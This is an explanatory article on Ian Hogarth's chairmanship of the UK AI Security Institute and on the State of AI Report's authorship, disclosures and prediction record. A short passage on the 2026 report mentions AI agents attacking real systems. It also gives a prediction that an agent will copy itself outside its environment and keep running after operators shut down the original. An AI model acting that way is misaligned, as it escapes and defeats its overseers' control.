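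Plural restructured in February, apparently of 2025, and moved its headquarters from London to Estonia, according to City AM's *AI Security Institute chair moves investment firm away from UK*. Hogarth and his co-founder Taavet Hinrikus had each controlled 20% of Plural UK Management, which AS Plural Estonia now owns entirely. Plural said that the change would "maximise operational efficiencies and flexibility" and that its British operations would continue. City AM linked the move to investors' fears of a British exit tax, but gave no evidence that tax was the reason.

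The move was awkward for the chair of a British public body, but it barely affected his conflicts of interest, which depend on what Plural owns and what he decides there. Journalists still describe the firm differently. In the same week of November 2026, Dina called it London-based, while *Estonia's Plural Raises €1B to Back European Deep Tech* (Stanislavova, 2026) called it Estonian. In February 2025, DSIT's register still listed his directorship of Plural UK Management and did not mention the Estonian company.

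### Whether he was still chair in 2026

DSIT appointed Hogarth for three consecutive terms, the last from 10 February to 9 December 2025. On 18 December, a written answer to Parliament by the minister Ian Murray (2025), *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, listed Hogarth's post among appointments that had ended.

Five months later, however, The New York Times interviewed Hogarth and described him as "now chair of the institute". AISI's website still listed him as "Our Chair" in June 2026, but this is weak evidence by itself because AISI is slow to update the site. In late November, its pages still placed the institute in a department that no longer existed. The interview is better evidence because Hogarth was speaking about the institute to a reporter who had visited it.

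The government does not seem to have announced a fourth term. The Cabinet Office minister Nick Thomas-Symonds (2026) told Parliament in *Ministers* that departments are generally supposed to announce direct ministerial appointments when they make them. Since December 2025, a government web page has collected these notices. But Thomas-Symonds (2026) added in *Public Appointments* that each department is responsible for publishing its own, so a missing notice may only mean that DSIT did not post one. Most likely, ministers extended Hogarth's term without announcing it, or he carried on informally.

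Andy Burnham, who became Prime Minister in the summer of 2026, scrapped DSIT and merged its responsibilities into a new business department, according to ITPro's *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department*. AISI moved to the Cabinet Office instead, under the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Henry de Zoete, who had helped to conceive the institute as an adviser to Sunak, became its director in August. Nate Burnikell became chief strategy officer and Beaumont returned to GCHQ, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*, which does not mention the chair.

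On 23 September the government appointed Jade Leung, until then AISI's chief technology officer, as the institute's vice-chair. The Cabinet Office's announcement, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), does not name a chair. An institute with a vice-chair normally has a chair too, but Hogarth could have left by then. At the end of November, AISI's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), signed its *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. Directors often sign such letters, so this is weak evidence about the chair.

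Hogarth was therefore almost certainly still acting as chair in May 2026, and no public record shows that he has left since. It is unclear whether he still held the post in early December. If he did, the Cabinet Office should publish a new register, because the February 2025 version lists an expired term and an agreement with the Permanent Secretary of an abolished department. Plural is about to invest €1 billion, some of it in AI infrastructure, and nobody outside the government can tell whether the recusal rules still apply to him.

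## The report under Benaich, 2023 to 2026

On 12 October 2023, almost four months after Hogarth's appointment, Benaich published the sixth edition, which Hogarth had not worked on. In a thread that day, Benaich described the team as "one member short". In the launch post, *State of AI Report 2023* (Benaich, 2023), he wrote that Hogarth had been "seconded" to the Taskforce and had "stepped back from writing this year".

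There seems to have been no earlier notice, and neither man appears to have said whether Hogarth would come back. Benaich's wording suggested that he might, since a secondment is temporary and "this year" implied that the next could be different. Hogarth's name has not returned to the cover.

### Who gets the credit

The 2022 cover carried only the names of Benaich and Hogarth. From 2023 Benaich's firm, Air Street Capital, appeared beside his own name.

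| Edition | Published | Main credit | Others credited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 12 October 2023 | Benaich, Air Street Capital | Othmane Sebbouh, Corina Gurau, Alex Chalmers |
| 2024 | 10 October 2024 | Benaich, Air Street Capital | Chalmers, as an author |
| 2025 | 9 October 2025 | Benaich, Air Street Capital | Zeke Gillman, Nell Norman, Ryan Tovcimak |
| 2026 | Autumn 2026 | Benaich, Air Street Capital | Nobody by name in the launch essay |

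In July 2026 the report's website called Benaich the "sole author" since 2023, but he had shared the credit at the time. All four members of the 2023 team signed the closing page of that year's deck. In the 2024 deck, Chalmers had his own entry under "About the authors" and signed the closing page with Benaich, so he was a co-author that year. The website's current page for that edition, *State of AI Report 2024* (Benaich, 2024), credits only Benaich and the firm. In Air Street Press, the firm's newsletter, Benaich thanked three collaborators on the 2025 report and called it "a team effort".

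Temporary staff do some of the work. For the 2026 edition, Air Street advertised for a research assistant, offering up to $3,000 for about 30 days of research, slide-making, fact-checking and organising the peer review.

The website still credits Hogarth as co-author for 2018 to 2022, but it calls only Benaich the report's "creator". In July 2026, it suggested a citation template for every year with only Benaich's name in it. Using that template for the 2021 edition would have omitted Hogarth, whose name came first in that year's credits. Hogarth is also missing from Air Street Capital's *About the State of AI* and from the page that now introduces the 2023 edition, also called *State of AI Report 2023* (Benaich, 2023). That page links to the original launch post, which explains his absence.

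Journalists have simplified the history too. Fortune interviewed both men about the report in 2021, but Kahn (2024) wrote in the same magazine that Benaich had produced it every year for the past seven years.

### Safety coverage without Hogarth

Benaich worries less than Hogarth about AI destroying humanity. *'France is a bit overhyped'* (Smith, 2023), published the day the 2023 edition came out, reported that Benaich was more concerned about misinformation and the effect of AI companion apps on young people. He also told Smith that being an "AI doomer" was in a way part of companies' fundraising strategy, whereas Hogarth had written in April that he thought the laboratories' leaders were sincere.

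The safety section nevertheless grew, from 13 slides in 2022 to 18 in 2023 and 30 in 2024. The decks also got longer, so the section's share of the slides rose only from about 11% to 14%.

The safety section's tone changed more than its size. Hogarth and Benaich had limited AI safety to catastrophic risks, and in 2023 Benaich's team widened the definition to risks from "minor to catastrophic". The section had opened with warnings in 2022, but now it opened with advice to take its contents "with a grain of salt". It also included a slide about well-known researchers who feared extinction, followed by one about their critics. Some of this would probably have happened with Hogarth still on the team, because the public argument about extinction was much louder in 2023 and any fair survey had to report both sides.

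In 2024 Benaich and Chalmers described a "vibe shift" from safety to acceleration, and noted that companies that had warned of extinction now had products to sell. They also asked whether governments would nationalise AI, and answered "Spoiler alert: no" in the slide's title. In *AI Nationalism*, Hogarth had expected governments to move towards nationalising AI.

The 2026 launch essay, *State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026), shows the difference most clearly. Hogarth had feared AI that could improve itself, whereas Benaich wrote that the branch of research he is "most excited about" is AI that helps build better AI. He added that nobody had yet demonstrated sustained, fully autonomous self-improvement, and he devoted a section to AI agents that had attacked real systems. Three of his nine predictions for 2027 concern safety, including one that an agent will copy itself outside its environment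 and keep running after its operators shut down the original.

### Sponsors and investments

Air Street calls the report independent and says that no AI vendor or laboratory sponsors it. There is no evidence against this. But Air Street, which publishes the report, is a venture capital firm that invests $500,000 to $10 million in each AI company it backs. Even without sponsors, the firm has a possible conflict of interest, because praise in a widely read report can help those companies find customers and further investors.

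Each deck from 2022 to 2024 ends with a statement that its authors have interests, "personally or via funds", in companies whose work they cite. In 2022, Hogarth listed Anthropic and Helsing, and Benaich linked to Air Street's portfolio. The 2023 and 2024 statements contain only the portfolio link and name no companies.

A link to a portfolio is a poor disclosure. Readers have to compare a long list with a deck of at least 160 slides to find the overlap. A firm's portfolio page also changes as the firm buys and sells, so someone reading the 2023 deck today may not see what Air Street owned then. The page also leaves out any investments the authors hold personally, although the statement mentions such holdings.

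Hogarth's fuller statement may have been incomplete. The 2022 deck has a whole slide on Conjecture, a London start-up that it describes as the first well-funded company to work purely on alignment. It also includes Stability AI in its comparison of safety and capabilities funding. Hogarth declared a stake in neither, but the government's register lists both among the shares he held when he became chair eight months later. The register gives no purchase dates, so he could have bought both stakes after the deck came out, but if he already had them, he should have declared them.

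After Hogarth left, Benaich's investments remained a possible conflict of interest. Smith pointed out in 2023 that Synthesia, which the report presented as a start-up winning real business customers, was an Air Street company. In the text of the 2026 essay, Benaich himself disclosed investments in Sereact, Wayve, Black Forest Labs and Odyssey while discussing robotics and simulated worlds, and in Profluent while discussing protein design. This is much better than a link, because readers learn of his interest as they read the praise.

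It does not settle whether he chose the examples fairly. The essay describes three systems for robots and vehicles in some detail, and two of them come from Wayve and Odyssey. Benaich says the evidence for Odyssey's robot arms comes from the company's own experiments, and he calls the results early. He also treats his investments as a source of knowledge ("I'm seeing this first hand"). This is reasonable, since investors see unpublished work, but he sees far more of the companies he backs than of their rivals.

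Financial interests in a whole sector are harder to spot. Benaich called it "a silly take" that Anthropic's Mythos model would make cybersecurity companies irrelevant, but he didn't mention there that Air Street invests in security companies. He may well have been right, and the shares did rebound.

Outside reviewers provide some check. Benaich thanked 25 in 2023 and 12 in 2024, compared with six in the last joint edition. But several have interests of their own. The 2023 reviewers included Alex Kendall, who runs Wayve, and Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, and the report covered both companies. Chalmers had advised technology companies, including AI laboratories, before he joined Air Street. The conflicts statement covers investors and advisers but does not mention former clients.

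### Coverage of Hogarth's institute

In the 2023 deck, Benaich's team wrote that "SOAI [State of AI] co-author Ian Hogarth" led the new British taskforce. They called it an apparent "world-first" for bringing people from industry and universities into government to assess the most advanced models. They were complimenting a colleague, but they disclosed the connection in the same bullet point. They also doubted that Britain's light regulation would last, and noted that British researchers had access to fewer than 1,000 Nvidia A100 chips in public clouds.

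The 2024 slide on AISI does not name Hogarth, and the conflicts statement does not mention him. A first-time reader could not have learned from those slides that the institute's chair had co-written the first five editions. Benaich and Chalmers should have repeated the previous year's disclosure, which took only a few words.

The omission does not seem to have hidden any favouritism. Benaich and Chalmers credited Britain with the world's first AI safety institute (AISI) and described Inspect, its free software for testing models. But they reported a debate about whether AISI should concentrate on setting standards, since its evaluations would depend more on companies' goodwill. They noted that the government had frozen plans for an Edinburgh supercomputer, and they called the commitments from the Bletchley Park summit, for which Hogarth's team had prepared research, high-level and non-binding.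 Benaich had predicted in 2023 that global governance would make little progress beyond voluntary promises, and he marked the prediction as correct based on the summit's results.

Hogarth is not among the named reviewers in 2023 or 2024, so there is no sign that he commented on the coverage of his own organisation. Benaich's 2026 launch essay doesn't mention AISI, although it discusses government control of AI and several safety tests.

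### The prediction record

The predictions are the easiest part of the report to check, because Air Street Capital's *AI predictions for 2027* lists every one since 2018 with a verdict and a reason, and the data are free to download. By July 2026 Air Street had graded 59 predictions, made from 2018 to 2024, and judged 31 right, 8 partly right and 20 wrong. The strict hit rate, which counts only the predictions that came fully true, was 53% (31 of 59). Giving half a point for each partly right prediction raises it to 59% (35 of 59).

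The 2025 predictions did worse, with two right, five partly right and three wrong. Air Street Capital's *How Accurate Is the State of AI Report?* gives the results by year, so readers can separate the years when Hogarth helped make the predictions from those since.

| Predictions made | Graded | Right | Partly right | Wrong | Strict hit rate | With half credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
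| Jointly, 2018–2022 | 39 | 21 | 4 | 14 | 54% | 59% |
| Under Benaich, 2023–2025 | 30 | 12 | 9 | 9 | 40% | 55% |
| All years | 69 | 33 | 13 | 23 | 48% | 57% |

The totals come from 33 ÷ 69 and (33 + 6.5) ÷ 69.

It would be a mistake to conclude that the report predicted better with Hogarth. For the 2023 and 2024 predictions together the strict rate was 50% and the half-credit rate 60%, almost the same as in the joint years. One bad year accounts for the gap. With so few predictions, the usual 95% margin of error on the 14-point difference in strict rates is

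1.96 × √(0.54 × 0.46 ÷ 39 + 0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 30) ≈ 0.235,

or about 24 points either way. The true difference could therefore be anything from 37 points in favour of the joint years to 10 points in favour of Benaich's. Even this assumes that the predictions are independent of one another, and several concern the same companies.

A bigger problem is that the authors grade their own predictions. Benaich's team graded the nine predictions he and Hogarth made in 2022 and marked five as right. Two are clear. Microsoft invested another $10 billion in OpenAI, and new audio tools attracted well over 100,000 users, though the prediction had specified developers. The other three are debatable. One was that someone would train a leading language model on ten times as much data as DeepMind's Chinchilla. The evidence was a report that GPT-4 had used 13 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, which is 9.3 times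 Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion. Another was that an AI company would make a deal with a site for user-generated content, such as Reddit. The evidence was a licence from Shutterstock, which sells stock images.

The third was that dedicated alignment organisations would receive more than $100 million. Benaich's team marked it as right because Anthropic had raised up to $4 billion. Counting Anthropic as an alignment organisation was consistent with the 2022 deck, but by April 2023 Hogarth saw the company as part of the race. A strict grader could mark two of the nine 2022 predictions as right instead of five. The year's other safety prediction, about biosafety-style rules for AGI laboratories, failed because no elected politician had backed them.

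Some of the 2023 verdicts are worse. Benaich had predicted that a large AI company would acquire a maker of chips for running AI models. The prediction read "acquires or builds" in the 2024 deck, where he and Chalmers marked it as right because several technology companies were developing their own chips. They cited no acquisition, so the original prediction failed. Air Street says on its accuracy page that the wording is "never edited after publication", but its own list of predictions records this change. Benaich and Chalmers also gave partial credit to a prediction that a generative AI company would be investigated over the 2024 American election, commenting "Not yet, but there's still time", and that verdict was still in place two years after the election.

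In other respects the record is stricter than it could be. Hogarth and Benaich marked some old misses as right in 2022, but the website's totals still count them as misses. Air Street also tells readers to treat the partial grades "with appropriate suspicion".

Grading standards may also have changed between the two periods. Only 4 of the 39 joint predictions received a partial grade, compared with 9 of the 30 since. Air Street now counts a threshold that someone "approached but not crossed" as a partial success. Under that rule, the 2021 prediction about a small image-recognition model, which Hogarth and Benaich marked as right, would have been partly right at best. If Benaich had been as generous and marked four of his nine partial successes as right, his strict hit rate would have been 16 out of 30, or 53%, and the difference between the periods would have disappeared.

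The predictions also varied in difficulty. Air Street writes that forecasting that nothing unusual will happen "would score well and say nothing". But its correct predictions include one from 2024 that challengers would make no meaningful dent in Nvidia's position, and a joint prediction from 2019 that self-driving cars would remain largely experimental.

An outside forecast exists for one of the jointly written reports. In Metaculus' *How many State of AI Report 2020 predictions will be judged true* (2020), 31 people estimated how many of the eight predictions from 2020 the authors would mark as right. Their median estimate was four, and the authors marked five as right. That is a fairly ordinary result, and the count depends on the authors' own verdicts, including generous ones.

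Even informed readers find it hard to judge in advance how difficult a prediction is. The education company DeepLearning.AI wrote in *The Year AI Went Industrial* that most of the 2025 predictions seemed like "matters of course", such as the one that AI agents would make more than 5% of a major retailer's online sales. Only two of the ten predictions came fully true, and the retail prediction was not among them.
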